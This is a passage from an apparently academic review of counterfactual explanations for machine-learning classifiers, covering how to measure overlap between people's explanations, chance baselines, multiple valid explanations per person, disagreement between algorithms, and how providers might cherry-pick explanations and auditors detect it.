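The low accuracy of the models is a more serious problem for any conclusion about personality. Suppose a quarter of the customers are highly neurotic, the model classifies a quarter of them as highly neurotic, and its scores for people with and without the trait follow bell curves of the same width. With an AUC of 0.618, only about 36 percent of the people in the class would be highly neurotic, compared with 25 percent if the model had chosen at random. Most of the explanations would concern people without the trait. The explanations would still be correct about the model, but different explanations for two people would not show two different ways of being neurotic.

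A weak signal may also make explanations more varied. When no feature predicts the trait well, the trees in a forest are likely to use many features that are associated with it only by chance in the training data. B's explanation includes pets and veterinarians, so the model used this spending, but that doesn't show that pet owners are anxious. Retraining the forest on other customers and explaining the same people again would show how much of each explanation depends on chance associations.

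Shared features do not always indicate a real similarity either. The web-page model misclassified a page about investments as adult, and the explanation shared the words "searches" and "domain" with the explanation of a page with real adult content. Martens and Provost found that the training page most similar to the investment page had 44 of its 57 words and was labeled "adult", perhaps by mistake. The overlap may therefore come from a fault in the training data.

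### Later studies of behaviour and skills

Studies since 2022 have applied local explanations to other data about people, though not all of them use counterfactuals. In *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (2023), Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira, Goethals and colleagues applied SEDC to data from the Flemish public employment service. The data have 5,000 yes-or-no features for skills, courses of study and languages. A model estimated how many jobs a set of skills would fit, and the class of interest was the top 10 percent.

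They explained the classifications of 1,000 CVs. The explanations contained 3.33 changes on average and never more than five, and SEDC took 56 seconds on average to find one. For CVs outside the favourable class, they also compared SEDC with LIME and SHAP by changing the most important features in order. Changing up to five features was enough to change the classification of 6.7 percent of these CVs with LIME, 27.2 percent with SHAP and all of them with SEDC. SEDC has an advantage in this test because it searches for changes in classification.

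People in these data had 11.04 skills on average, and Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira and colleagues compare this figure with the 3.33 changes. But when the explanation consists of skills to add, the search chooses from nearly 5,000 missing skills, so the number of skills a person already has is not the right comparison.

Explanations that add features can also overlap more easily. Two people with no skills in common still lack most of the same 5,000 skills, and the same addition may help both. Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira and colleagues ranked the skills that appeared most often in explanations for people with IT degrees. They calculated that learning the top suggestions would bring more people into the favourable class than learning the two skills employers ask for most. Such general advice is possible only if the same skills help many people, so the low overlap in the spending study may not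 apply to explanations that suggest additions.

Other researchers have used local explanations in education. *KTCF* (2026) describes the field as relatively underexplored and lists counterfactual studies from 2021 to 2023 on predicting whether students will pass a course, fail it or drop out.

*Evaluating the Explainers* (2022) compares several explanation methods on students' behaviour in online courses, using 100 representative students from each course. For one course, the methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features in total. The methods agreed on some of these but scored their importance differently. LIME, for example, gave no importance to the first weeks of the course. The model and the students were the same throughout, so these differences come from the methods. Comparing two people's explanations is therefore meaningful only if both come from the same method.

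There is also some evidence of real differences between people. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning*, used smartphone data on sleep, movement and phone use to forecast the mental health of 215 college students. Many features varied in importance from student to student, while some were consistently important. When the deep-learning models were given information about which student the data came from, their scores rose by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

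One possible reason is that the same behaviour means different things for different students. A late night may be a warning sign for one student but not for another who always sleeps late. But the models may instead have learned each student's usual mental health, which would improve the forecasts even if the behaviour meant the same for everyone.

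## Measuring the overlap between two people's explanations

In the spending study, most pairs of people in the class had explanations with no features in common. The meaning of this finding depends on the measure of overlap and on how much the explanations would have overlapped if the search had picked features at random.

### Three measures

The Jaccard index of two explanations *A* and *B* is the number of features they share divided by the number of features in either:

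*J(A, B)* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

It is 1 if the explanations are identical and 0 if they share nothing. The overlap coefficient divides by the size of the smaller explanation instead:

*O(A, B)* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

The overlap between two explanations is 1 whenever one contains all of the other. The share of unique explanations is the percentage of people whose exact explanation nobody else received, so it does not account for partial overlap.

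The eight published explanations from the spending study show how the first two measures differ. C's explanation consists of "Shops", "Internal Account Transfer ($)" and "Subscription ($)", and D's consists of "Shops" and "Subscription ($)". Two of these three features are in both explanations, so their Jaccard index is 2/3. A's explanation has five features and shares only "Shops" with D's, so their index is 1/6.

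| Pair | Sizes | Shared features | Jaccard index | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 3 and 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B and D | 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B and E | 4 and 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 5 and 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| A and H | 5 and 9 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| D and H | 2 and 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over all 28 pairs, the mean Jaccard index is 0.22 and the mean overlap coefficient is 0.41, although all eight explanations are unique.

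The Jaccard index is always low for explanations of very different lengths, even if the longer one contains every feature in the shorter. D's two features and H's nine could never have had an index above 2/9. The overlap coefficient tends to be high when one explanation is very long, because that explanation is likely to contain most of the features in any shorter one. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) list the explanations that several algorithms gave for one refused loan applicant. SEDC changed one feature, the applicant's bank account, while WIT changed all 14. The overlap coefficient of these two explanations is 1, and their Jaccard index is 0.07.

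The three measures can also disagree about which group of people has the most in common. Here are three invented groups of four people:

| Group | Explanations | Mean Jaccard index | Mean overlap coefficient | Unique explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*a*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*, *e*}, {*a*, *f*, *g*} | 0.27 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 2 | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*}, {*a*, *e*} | 0.33 | 0.50 | 100% |
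| 3 | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*c*, *d*}, {*e*, *f*} | 0.17 | 0.17 | 50% |

Group 1 has the most in common by the overlap coefficient, group 2 by the Jaccard index, and group 3 by the share of unique explanations.

### What the spending study measured

The published article, *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Behavioral Data*, has a histogram of "pairwise similarity" for each personality trait, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap. It gives no formula in the captions or the discussion of the results. A 2022 conference poster by Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues, *Explainable AI to Gain Insight into Big Five Personality Predictions*, says that a similarity of 1 means two explanations are the same. This rules out the overlap coefficient, which would also give C and D a 1. The Jaccard index fits, and some of the same researchers used it in their work on metafeatures.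 The finding that most pairs share nothing holds under either measure, because both are zero for exactly the same pairs.

The finding that 91.1 percent of the explanations for neuroticism are unique is less clear. In their seminar slides, also titled *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Behavioral Data*, the researchers describe uniqueness only as "variety of features in explanations". The figure could be the share of people whose explanation nobody else received. It could also be the number of different explanations divided by the number of people, which is always at least as high. In group 3 above, the first reading gives 50 percent and the second 75 percent.

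If the second reading is correct, the share of people with an explanation of their own could be as low as 82 percent, if every repeated explanation belonged to exactly two people. The article gives its figure right after the histogram of pairs, so the figure could even be the share of pairs with no overlap, though the wording fits this less well.

### What chance predicts

Suppose every explanation consisted of two features drawn at random from *M*. For two people's explanations to share nothing, both of the second person's features must come from the *M* − 2 that the first person's explanation left out. The probability of this is

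(*M* − 2)/*M* × (*M* − 3)/(*M* − 1)

| Features to choose from | Pairs of explanations that share nothing |
|---|---|
| 578 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 92.1% |
| 20 | 80.5% |
| 8 | 53.6% |

Most pairs of explanations would share no features even if the explanations for the whole class came from the same eight features. For explanations with *m* and *n* features, the expected number of shared features is *mn*/*M*.

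The chance of overlap is often even lower on sparse data. If likes were spread randomly, two average Facebook users would have about 0.5 liked pages in common. If each explanation consisted of three pages picked at random from the user's own 170 likes, a given common page would be in both explanations with probability (3/170)², or about 0.0003. Only about one pair of users in 6,000 would have explanations that share a page.

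Real explanations do not use all features equally often. If feature *j* appears in a share *p*ⱼ of the explanations, both members of a random pair have it with probability *p*ⱼ². The expected number of shared features is therefore

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*_M²

This holds even if some features tend to appear together. In a small group the sum is slightly too high, because it includes pairing people with themselves. Since each overlapping pair shares at least one feature, at most this share of pairs can have anything in common.

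Most pairs of explanations can have no overlap even when some features are common, because the sum squares each feature's frequency. Suppose explanations have two features on average, "Shops" is in 40 percent of them, "Subscription ($)" is in 20 percent, and the other 576 features are equally common. The sum of the squared frequencies is then 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.003, or about 0.20, so at least about 80 percent of pairs would have no overlap.

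Under the formula, if a feature were in more than 71 percent of the explanations, more than half of all pairs would share it. In the published spending study, most pairs share nothing, so no feature can be that common. This rules out a single reason that applies to nearly everyone in the class, but one feature could still be in 70 percent of the explanations.

The result also doesn't show that the explanations were as varied as random ones. "Most pairs" shared no feature, but "most" could mean 99 percent or 51 percent. If 49 percent of pairs did share a feature, that would be about 70 times as many as random two-feature explanations would produce, and strong evidence that the people in the class had something in common.

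The average number of shared features depends only on how often each feature appears, so a list of the most frequent features and how often each appears would be more informative than the average. A similar ranking method, BoCSoR, already exists. Maratea and Lugubre, in *BoXoR-C*, describe it as scoring each feature by how often it changes the class.

Shuffling the explanations among the people would change neither the average nor the histogram. Finding out whether the explanations reflect behaviour would require comparing them with that behaviour, for example by checking whether customers with similar spending receive more similar explanations than customers with different spending.

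### Why the eight published explanations overlap so much

Among the eight people with the highest scores in the class, 24 of the 28 pairs share a feature. Their explanations are longer than most, but length alone does not explain this overlap, since two random explanations with four features each, drawn from 578, would share a feature only 2.7 percent of the time. The high scores probably matter too. A random forest gives a customer a very high score only when many of its trees put the customer in the class, so the top customers tend to have the features that the trees use most. A customer near the threshold can be in the class because of less common features, and changing one or two of them may be enough to take the customer out of it.

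When some features are popular, the length of the explanations has a large effect on their overlap. The eight people share an average of 1.21 features per pair. If each explanation were cut to two randomly chosen features, about the average length in the study, the expected average would fall to 0.40. At least 60 percent of the pairs would then be expected to share no features, so even these eight people would appear to overlap as little as the rest of the class. The real effect of shortening may be smaller, because a shorter explanation would probably include the strongest features, and "Shops" seems to be one of them.

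### Why the share of unique explanations depends on the sample

A person is more likely to share an explanation with someone else in a larger group. Suppose a model had 1,000 possible explanations, all equally likely. In a group of *n* people, the probability that no one else gets a given person's explanation is 0.999 to the power *n* − 1.

| People explained | People whose explanation nobody else has | Different explanations per 100 people |
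|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.1% | 99.6 |
| 100 | 90.6% | 95.2 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 10.0 |

The model and the variety of behaviour are the same in every row. The mean Jaccard index avoids this problem because sampling more people makes it more precise without raising or lowering it on average.

The 91.1 percent in the spending study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people it covers. The article's scores for random guessing imply that the model put 29.8 percent of customers in the neuroticism class. That would be about 1,900 people if the 91.1 percent covers all 6,408 customers, or about 380 if it covers only the fifth held back for testing in one round. If all explanations were equally likely, reaching 91.1 percent would take about 20,000 possible explanations for the larger group, but only about 4,000 for the smaller one.

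### Amounts, frequencies and directions

Each spending category has two features, its share of transactions and its share of money. These usually rise and fall together, so a small difference in their effects can determine which one the search picks. F and H both have department stores in their explanations, but one has the share of transactions and the other has the share of money, and their Jaccard index is zero.

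If the two features for each category count as one, F and H share "Department Stores" and "Shops", and their index rises to 0.20. Among the eight people, the number of pairs with no overlap falls from four to zero, and the mean index rises from 0.22 to 0.27. G's explanation also shrinks from four features to three, because "Tobacco" was in it twice, and H's shrinks from nine to eight. Eight is the size printed in the article for H, although the article counts G's two tobacco features separately.

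Merging the features barely changes the chance baseline. With 293 features instead of 578, two random pairs of features would still have none in common 98.6 percent of the time.

Two explanations can also contain the same feature but require opposite changes. *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Behavioral Data* describes one person who would have had to use Square Cash more often to leave the neuroticism class. Since the extracted rules put both light and heavier users of the app in that class, someone else's explanation could require using it less. The ordinary Jaccard index counts "more Square Cash" and "less Square Cash" as full agreement. Counting an increase and a decrease as separate features would distinguish them.

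The direction of change makes no difference to the overlap among the eight published explanations, because every feature they share would have had to change in the same direction. Direction can matter only for features where some people are above the reference value and others are below it. When the reference value is zero, as with likes and visits, features can only go down. In the spending study, at most 182 of the 578 features could have appeared with opposite directions. These are the eight general features and two features for each of the 87 categories that could have had a median above zero.

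Algorithms sometimes change the same feature in opposite directions, even for one person. For the loan applicant in the example of Goethals and colleagues, an algorithm in the NICE family raised the savings figure from 125 to 136, while WIT lowered it to 102. Even when the direction was the same, the new values differed. The applicant's residence time fell from 22 to 8, 0.25 or 0, depending on the algorithm. If explanations include the new values, anyone measuring their overlap has to decide whether these reductions count as the same change.

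### Grouping fine-grained features

One can also combine related categories into metafeatures. For example, the two women in the spending study who fit the same global rule have explanations with a Jaccard index of zero. The first woman's explanation contained gas stations, Square Cash and taxis, and the second's contained the average transaction amount, clothing and accessories, fast food and public transport. If gas stations, taxis and public transport were a single "transport" metafeature, the explanations would have two and four features, with one in common, and the index would be 1/5. But a driver and a bus passenger would then count as alike, which may not match what the model learned.

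One can group features after computing the explanations, as in this example, or let the search remove whole groups, such as all of a customer's fast-food purchases at once. The two methods can give different results. The second may give shorter explanations, but each item can stand for dozens of purchases, so a shorter explanation no longer means that less behaviour would have had to be different.

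The main evidence on grouping comes from a study in which Ramon and colleagues used metafeatures (groups of features) to extract global rules. Experts had sorted the features into categories for two of the nine data sets. Ramon and colleagues also grouped the features in all nine automatically with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the large table of people and features by two smaller ones, one linking people to groups and the other linking groups to features. They assigned each feature to the group with the strongest link. A person's value for a group was the share of their active features that belonged to it.

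The researchers trained small decision trees to imitate a logistic regression model, once with the original features and once with groups of features. To measure stability, they drew ten random samples from the training data, extracted a tree from each, and averaged the Jaccard index of the trees' features over all 45 pairs. Because the program formed new groups for every sample, they counted two groups as the same if they shared at least 14 of their top 20 features (a Jaccard index above 0.5).

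| Data set | Number of groups | Stability, original features | Stability, automatic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1m | 10 | 8.5% | 75.2% |
| TaFeng | 10 | 20.4% | 76.6% |
| LibimSeTi | 10 | 24.3% | 65.4% |
| Flickr | 30 | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| Facebook | 70 | 11.7% | 18.8% |
| 20news | 70 | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| MovieLens 100k | 100 | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| YahooMovies | 100 | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Airline | 700 | 33.1% | 17.7% |

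Stability rose on five data sets and fell on four, and the difference was not statistically significant. The printed average gain is 8.8 points, but the nine rows average 15.7. The number of groups seems to explain much of the pattern. Stability rose sharply on the three data sets with ten groups and fell on all three with 100 or more. Ramon and colleagues found the same when they varied the number of groups within a data set. With fewer groups, the same group is more likely to appear in two trees.

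Some of this increase would occur by chance. A tree with four levels, the depth that worked best for the MovieLens 1m groups, can make up to 15 splits, so it could use most of the ten groups. If two trees each used eight of the ten at random, their Jaccard index would average 0.67, so the stability of 75.2 percent may be only slightly better than chance.

The expert categories also made the rules more stable. On the Facebook data, 50 expert categories raised stability from 11.7 to 50.4 percent, while the automatic groups raised it only to 18.8 percent. This comparison favours the expert categories because they stayed the same in every sample. When Ramon and colleagues kept the automatic groups fixed as well, the two were about equally stable.

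Explanations can overlap more yet describe the model less accurately. With 18 expert categories for the MovieLens 1m data, stability rose from 8.5 to 46.0 percent, but the rules matched only 71.5 percent of the model's classifications, down from 75.5 percent. The automatic groups matched the model more closely than the original features did on eight of the nine data sets, and by an average of 6.05 percentage points over all nine, a significant difference.

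These figures all compare rules extracted from different samples of the training data. They show that grouping can change overlap a lot, but they don't measure how much it would change the overlap between two people's counterfactual explanations.

### Measures from research on disagreement

Several other measures come from research on the "disagreement problem", which arises when different methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 21 said two explanations disagree if their top features differ, 19 mentioned the direction of a feature's effect, and 18 mentioned the order of the top features. All but one thought the sizes of the weights were not comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues turned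 these answers into six measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Usable for unordered sets? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Shared features among the top *k*, divided by *k* | Yes, for sets of equal size |
| Sign agreement | The same, but the direction must match | Yes, for sets of equal size |
| Rank agreement | The same, but the position must match | No |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, but position and direction must match | No |
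| Rank correlation | The order of a chosen set of features | No |
| Pairwise rank agreement | The relative order of each pair of chosen features | No |

Feature agreement is closely related to the measures for counterfactual explanations. For two sets of *k* features, it equals the overlap coefficient and ranks pairs in the same order as the Jaccard index. For example, two top-five lists with two features in common have a feature agreement of 0.40 but a Jaccard index of 0.25. The four measures that use order do not apply to a counterfactual explanation, because it is an unordered set. One could compare the order in which SEDC removed the features, but that order describes the search and does not affect the classification once all of them have been removed.

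Feature agreement needs a chance baseline too. Two random top-five lists agree on average on 25 percent of their features if there are 20 to choose from, and on 0.9 percent if there are 578. Low agreement on behavioural data may therefore be further above chance than high agreement on a table with few features.

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2023) traces how these measures developed. The first study of disagreement used only Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that counts how many pairs of features two explanations put in the same order and how many in the opposite order. It suits explanations that give every feature a weight. But on sparse data, most features are inactive and have zero weight, so nearly all pairs are ties, and the result depends heavily on how the formula treats ties.

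Brughmans and colleagues found that no earlier study had measured disagreement between counterfactual methods. They compared methods on 40 data sets and found high disagreement, even though the methods in each comparison explained the same model's classification of the same person.

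## Many valid explanations for the same person

A person can have several valid explanations with no features in common, but studies of overlap usually compare only one explanation per person. Two people's explanations can therefore differ simply because of which ones the algorithm returned. Low overlap between two people's explanations is evidence of a difference between the people only if it is lower than the overlap between different explanations of the same person.

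### Two visitors with three pages in common

The person in the earlier example visited *p*, which adds 0.7 to the score, and *q*, *r* and *s*, which add 0.3 each. That person has two explanations, {*p*} and {*q*, *r*, *s*}. Suppose a second person visited *q*, *r*, *s* and a new page *t*, which also adds 0.3. The second person's score is 1.2, and removing any one page lowers it to 0.9, below the threshold of 1.0, so this person has four explanations: {*q*}, {*r*}, {*s*} and {*t*}.

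An algorithm that returns one shortest explanation per person gives the first person {*p*} and might give the second {*q*}. These have no overlap, although three of each person's four pages are the same. The Jaccard indices for all eight pairs look different:

| First person's explanation | {*q*} | {*r*} | {*s*} | {*t*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*p*} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {*q*, *r*, *s*} | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

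The mean similarity between the two people's explanations is 0.125. Within each person it is zero, because neither has two explanations that share a page. By this measure, each person's explanations are more similar to the other person's than to one another.

Inferring unique behaviour from low overlap assumes that different explanations mean different reasons, and that different reasons mean different behaviour. The first assumption fails if each person also has valid explanations that the algorithm did not return. It holds only if the overlap stays low when one compares all of one person's explanations with all of another's.

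The first person's only minimum-size explanation is {*p*}, and the second person never visited *p*. This supports the claim that the strongest evidence about the two people differs. It does not show that their behaviour was unique, since pages that both of them visited can also explain either verdict.

### A Facebook user with five one-page explanations

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a real case of this kind. They used data on which Facebook pages 587,745 American users had liked, and kept the 10,822 pages that at least 1,000 users had liked. A logistic regression estimated each user's probability of being over 50. An imaginary advertiser targeted the top 1 percent, those with a probability above 41.1 percent.

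One of the targeted users was 34 years old, had liked 64 pages and had a probability of 42 percent. The search found at least five explanations, each consisting of a single page: Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen and Brain Pickings. If the user had not liked just one of these pages, the advertiser would not have targeted them. All ten pairs of these explanations have a Jaccard index of zero.

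This user has many explanations because the score is so close to the threshold. A probability of 42 percent means odds of 0.724, and 41.1 percent means odds of 0.698. In a logistic regression each like multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so any liked page with a factor above about 1.04 is an explanation by itself. The user may well have more explanations than the five the paper prints. If two users had exactly this record and each received one of the five at random, their explanations would have nothing in common 80 percent of the time.

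SHAP was less consistent on the same user. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran it five times, with 4,100 altered records each time, and listed the three most important pages from each run. Only the Paul McCartney page was in all five lists. All the listed weights were between 0.127 and 0.182, so small sampling errors could change the ranking. Getting the same three pages every time required eight times as many altered records, which raised the running time from 3 to 21 seconds per run.

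They then repeated the test on 500 randomly chosen users from the targeted group. The more pages a user had liked, the less the five SHAP runs agreed. For most of the users with the longest records, only one page was in the top three in all five runs. The SHAP runs took about an hour in total, while finding one counterfactual explanation for each of the 500 users took about 15 seconds. Users with more likes had longer counterfactual explanations, but these were still short relative to the number of likes.

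The counterfactual search gives the same explanation every time, but other explanations can also be valid, as with the user who has five.

### The effect of preferring popular pages

The shortest explanations often contain obscure pages that mean little to the reader. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore also ran the search with a higher cost for removing less popular pages. The first explanation found for three users changed as follows:

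| User | Shortest explanation first | Popular pages preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | "It's a Wonderful Life", a religious page | "Reading", "American Idol", "Classical" |
| 38 | "The Hollywood Gossip", a page in memory of the dead | "Pink Floyd", "Dancing With The Stars", "The Ellen DeGeneres Show", "American Idol" |
| 108 | "Six Degrees Of Separation", a page about spelling "their" | "Star Trek", a breast cancer awareness page |

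No user's new explanation shares a page with their old one. The preference for popular pages also changed the overlap between users, although both searches used the same model and likes. The first explanations for users 11 and 38 had no page in common, but their new ones share "American Idol", which raises their Jaccard index from 0 to 0.17. An increase is expected because two people are more likely to have both liked a popular page than an obscure one.

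### Every explanation for two refused loans

Another case in the same paper comes closest to a full comparison. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals. The data covered 71,938 three-year loans at 13 percent interest, with 12 features of each application. A simulated lender refused applicants whose estimated probability of default was above 23 percent. The search for explanations removed a feature by setting it to its average.

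The paper lists all the explanations found for two refused applications, Loan 1 and Loan 4. SHAP gave both applicants the same most important features, but Loan 1 had six explanations and Loan 4 had 15. Only one explanation, that the loan amount was too high, was on both lists. Either list could be incomplete because the published algorithm stops after 30 rounds.

Comparing the overlap within and between the two applicants' lists first requires deciding how to treat the credit score. Two of the 12 features are the upper and lower ends of the range that contains the applicant's FICO score, a widely used American credit score, so they carry almost the same information. If they count as a single feature, a below-average FICO score is enough to explain the refusal of Loan 4. Eleven of its 15 explanations then become redundant, because each combines one end of the range with another feature, and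 the number of explanations falls to four, compared with five for Loan 1.

| Explanations compared | Mean Jaccard index, all 12 features | Mean Jaccard index, FICO features merged |
|---|---|---|
| Loan 1 with each other | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Loan 4 with each other | 0.15 | 0 |
| Loan 1 with Loan 4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

With all 12 features, explanations for different applicants overlap less than explanations for the same applicant, which suggests a real difference between the two applicants. Merging the FICO features reverses this result. Two applicants are far too few for a general conclusion, but the example shows that the result can depend on how finely a person's record is divided into features.

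The choice of reference values matters even more. An average is a poor guide to what is normal for a particular applicant, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues also tried predicting each feature's reference value from the other 11 features, using a linear regression fitted to the applicants the lender would have accepted. Loan 1 was $16,122 larger than average but only $123 larger than predicted. The applicant's income was $9,065 below average but $32,568 below the prediction.

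With these values, the loan amount was no longer a reason for refusal. Loans 1 and 4 each had a single explanation, a low income, so their overlap rose to 1. Low income was also the only explanation for one of the two other refused loans in the example, and one of three explanations for the other. According to the paper, averages may suit an investor who wants to know why a loan is risky, while model-based values may suit the applicant. Choosing values to suit the reader can therefore determine whether two applicants seem to have been refused for the same reason.

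### Disagreement between algorithms

Brughmans and colleagues measured how much the explanations of a single verdict vary between algorithms. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 data sets with 5 to 168 features. For 200 cases per data set, they collected explanations from ten counterfactual algorithms, from SHAP, and from Anchors, which finds a rule sufficient for the verdict. This gave 192,000 explanations.

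In one example, a model predicted that a woman earned less than $50,000 a year. To reverse the prediction, a version of NICE changed only her capital gains, while SEDC changed her marital status, family relationship, sex, age and two measures of education. Both explanations are valid, but they share no features. Someone who saw only the NICE explanation would not learn that changing her sex could be part of what reversed the prediction.

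Brughmans and colleagues used two measures to describe the whole set of explanations for a case. Feature exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, and feature span is the share that at least one includes.

| Explanations from | Exclusion, random forest | Exclusion, neural network | Span, random forest | Span, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four algorithms that look only for small changes | 97.0% | 97.8% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
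| Six algorithms that also look for realistic cases | 98.6% | 98.4% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| All ten | 99.6% | 99.6% | 62.1% | 63.3% |

Someone who can choose among all ten algorithms could avoid almost any feature and include well over half of them. Avoiding a feature is easy partly because many explanations are short. The sparsest version of NICE changed about 15 percent of the features on average, so a single explanation from it leaves out about 85 percent on average. Someone could include well over half of the features partly because some of the other algorithms change many at once.

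Some pairs of algorithms disagreed much more than others. For the random forests, 71 percent of the features in an explanation from DiCE, an algorithm designed to produce varied counterfactuals, were missing from SEDC's explanation of the same case. Two versions of NICE with similar aims agreed far better, with only 17 and 8 percent of their features missing from each other's explanations. Some of the measured disagreement may come from failed searches. CBR changed 55 percent of the features on average, yet for most other methods, at least 72 percent of the features they changed were missing from CBR's explanations. This could happen if the calculation treated a failed search as an empty explanation.

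Studies of overlap between people usually apply one algorithm to everyone, so low overlap can't come from differences between algorithms. But the algorithm determines which of each person's explanations are compared, and another algorithm could give a different amount of overlap for the same people.

### Choosing an explanation that suits the provider

A person can have many valid explanations even in a table with few columns. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* reports more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit data set with 20 features. Some of these may change the same features to different values.

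The paper distinguishes cooperative from adversarial situations. Developers looking for faults in their own model benefit from having many explanations. A bank that has refused a loan has different interests from the applicant, and no mathematical rule requires it to choose the explanation that would help the applicant contest the decision. The paper adds that an examiner who can query the model to check the explanations would do better to ignore them and test the model directly for discrimination.

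Goethals and colleagues describe how a company could exploit this freedom without changing its model or stating anything false. It could switch to another kind of explanation, adjust the algorithm's settings, or rerun a random algorithm until it produces a convenient explanation. The refused loan applicant in their example could have received SEDC's explanation, which names only the bank account, or DiCE's, which names only other investments. A company might do this to hide discrimination, avoid blame, promote its beliefs or increase its profits. The paper is mainly conceptual and does not measure how often companies do this.

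Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models for which slightly altering a person's data, such as their age by half a year, led the search to a counterfactual that required a change up to 20 times smaller.

### Whether an auditor can detect cherry-picking

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking relative to a fixed procedure, which specifies the models, the explanation algorithms and a rule for ranking the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first.

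They tested detection on census data, with a random forest that predicts income. DiCE produced ten explanations per person, each from a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). An imaginary provider avoided every explanation that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor had the provider's code and could rerun everything.

Whether the auditor could catch the provider breaking its stated ranking rule depended on the rule. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the original case, checking ten people was enough to show that the claim was false. When it claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the same ten cases. The provider had passed over an explanation with fewer changes for eight of the first 100 people. For the other 92, it could avoid the sensitive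 features without breaking its stated rule. An auditor who checked ten of the 100 at random would miss all eight about 42 percent of the time.

Hinns and colleagues also tested whether averages would reveal the manipulation. They ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanations, each time with and without access to the sensitive features. For each run, they averaged the number of changes over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features were shorter on average than the unrestricted ones. DiCE stops at the first valid explanation it finds, so it can find a shorter one by luck when it has fewer features to choose from.

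Even an auditor with all the code and seeds cannot tell whether the provider tried other seeds first and discarded the results. An auditor with only the explanations would find such selection almost impossible to detect. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend rules that apply before providers generate explanations, such as declaring their seeds and following a standard procedure for their industry.

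Researchers studying overlap cannot separate differences between people from differences between runs if they run a randomized algorithm only once per person. Running it several times per person would let them estimate both.

### Models that are equally accurate

A company that retrains its model may get one that is just as accurate but has a different decision boundary. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* compared gradient-boosted trees with logistic regression on the German credit data. For a typical person whom both models classified the same way, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression.

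Models with similar error rates can also differ in the size of their explanations. On a breast cancer data set, a linear regression and a random forest both had low error rates. The linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, and the forest had none.

Two other results suggest that the model has little effect on how many features the explanations use. In the experiment by Hinns and colleagues, retraining the forest with a new seed changed the average explanation size less than rerunning DiCE did. Brughmans and colleagues found that the feature spans for their two kinds of model were more than 99 percent correlated across data sets. Neither result shows whether the model affects which features are used, because the average size could stay the same even if the features in every person's explanation changed.

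Theoretical work has begun to address the problem. Pawelczyk (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, derives an upper limit on the size of the change a counterfactual requires when several models are almost equally good. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) notes that it is then unclear which counterfactual to give. None of these studies retrained a model on behavioural data and checked whether each person's explanation stayed the same. Such a test would be especially informative for the inaccurate models in the spending study.

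### Giving people several explanations

Having many explanations can be useful. Someone who cannot raise their income may be able to ask for a smaller loan, but a single explanation might mention only income. Wachter and colleagues suggest that some explanations should combine changes that belong together, such as a new income and a new career.

Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, give two further arguments for offering several explanations. First, research on teaching has found that students who learn a difficult idea from a single analogy often misunderstand it, while several well-chosen analogies help. Second, a program rarely has information about what a person needs, so it can offer several explanations and let the person choose. They also cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people who received several explanations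 understood a classification better and were more satisfied.

Their review lists 33 methods that return more than one counterfactual, which differ in what they vary:

- Some vary the balance between goals. One explanation may change few features, while another changes more features by smaller amounts.
- Some look for altered cases that are far apart. DiCE, for example, searches for a whole set at once and rewards distance between its members.
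- Some vary the actions that a person would have to take, for example by suggesting an increase in a feature in one explanation and a decrease in another.

Other researchers prefer to choose for the user. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) pools the results of nine algorithms and selects one explanation by several criteria.

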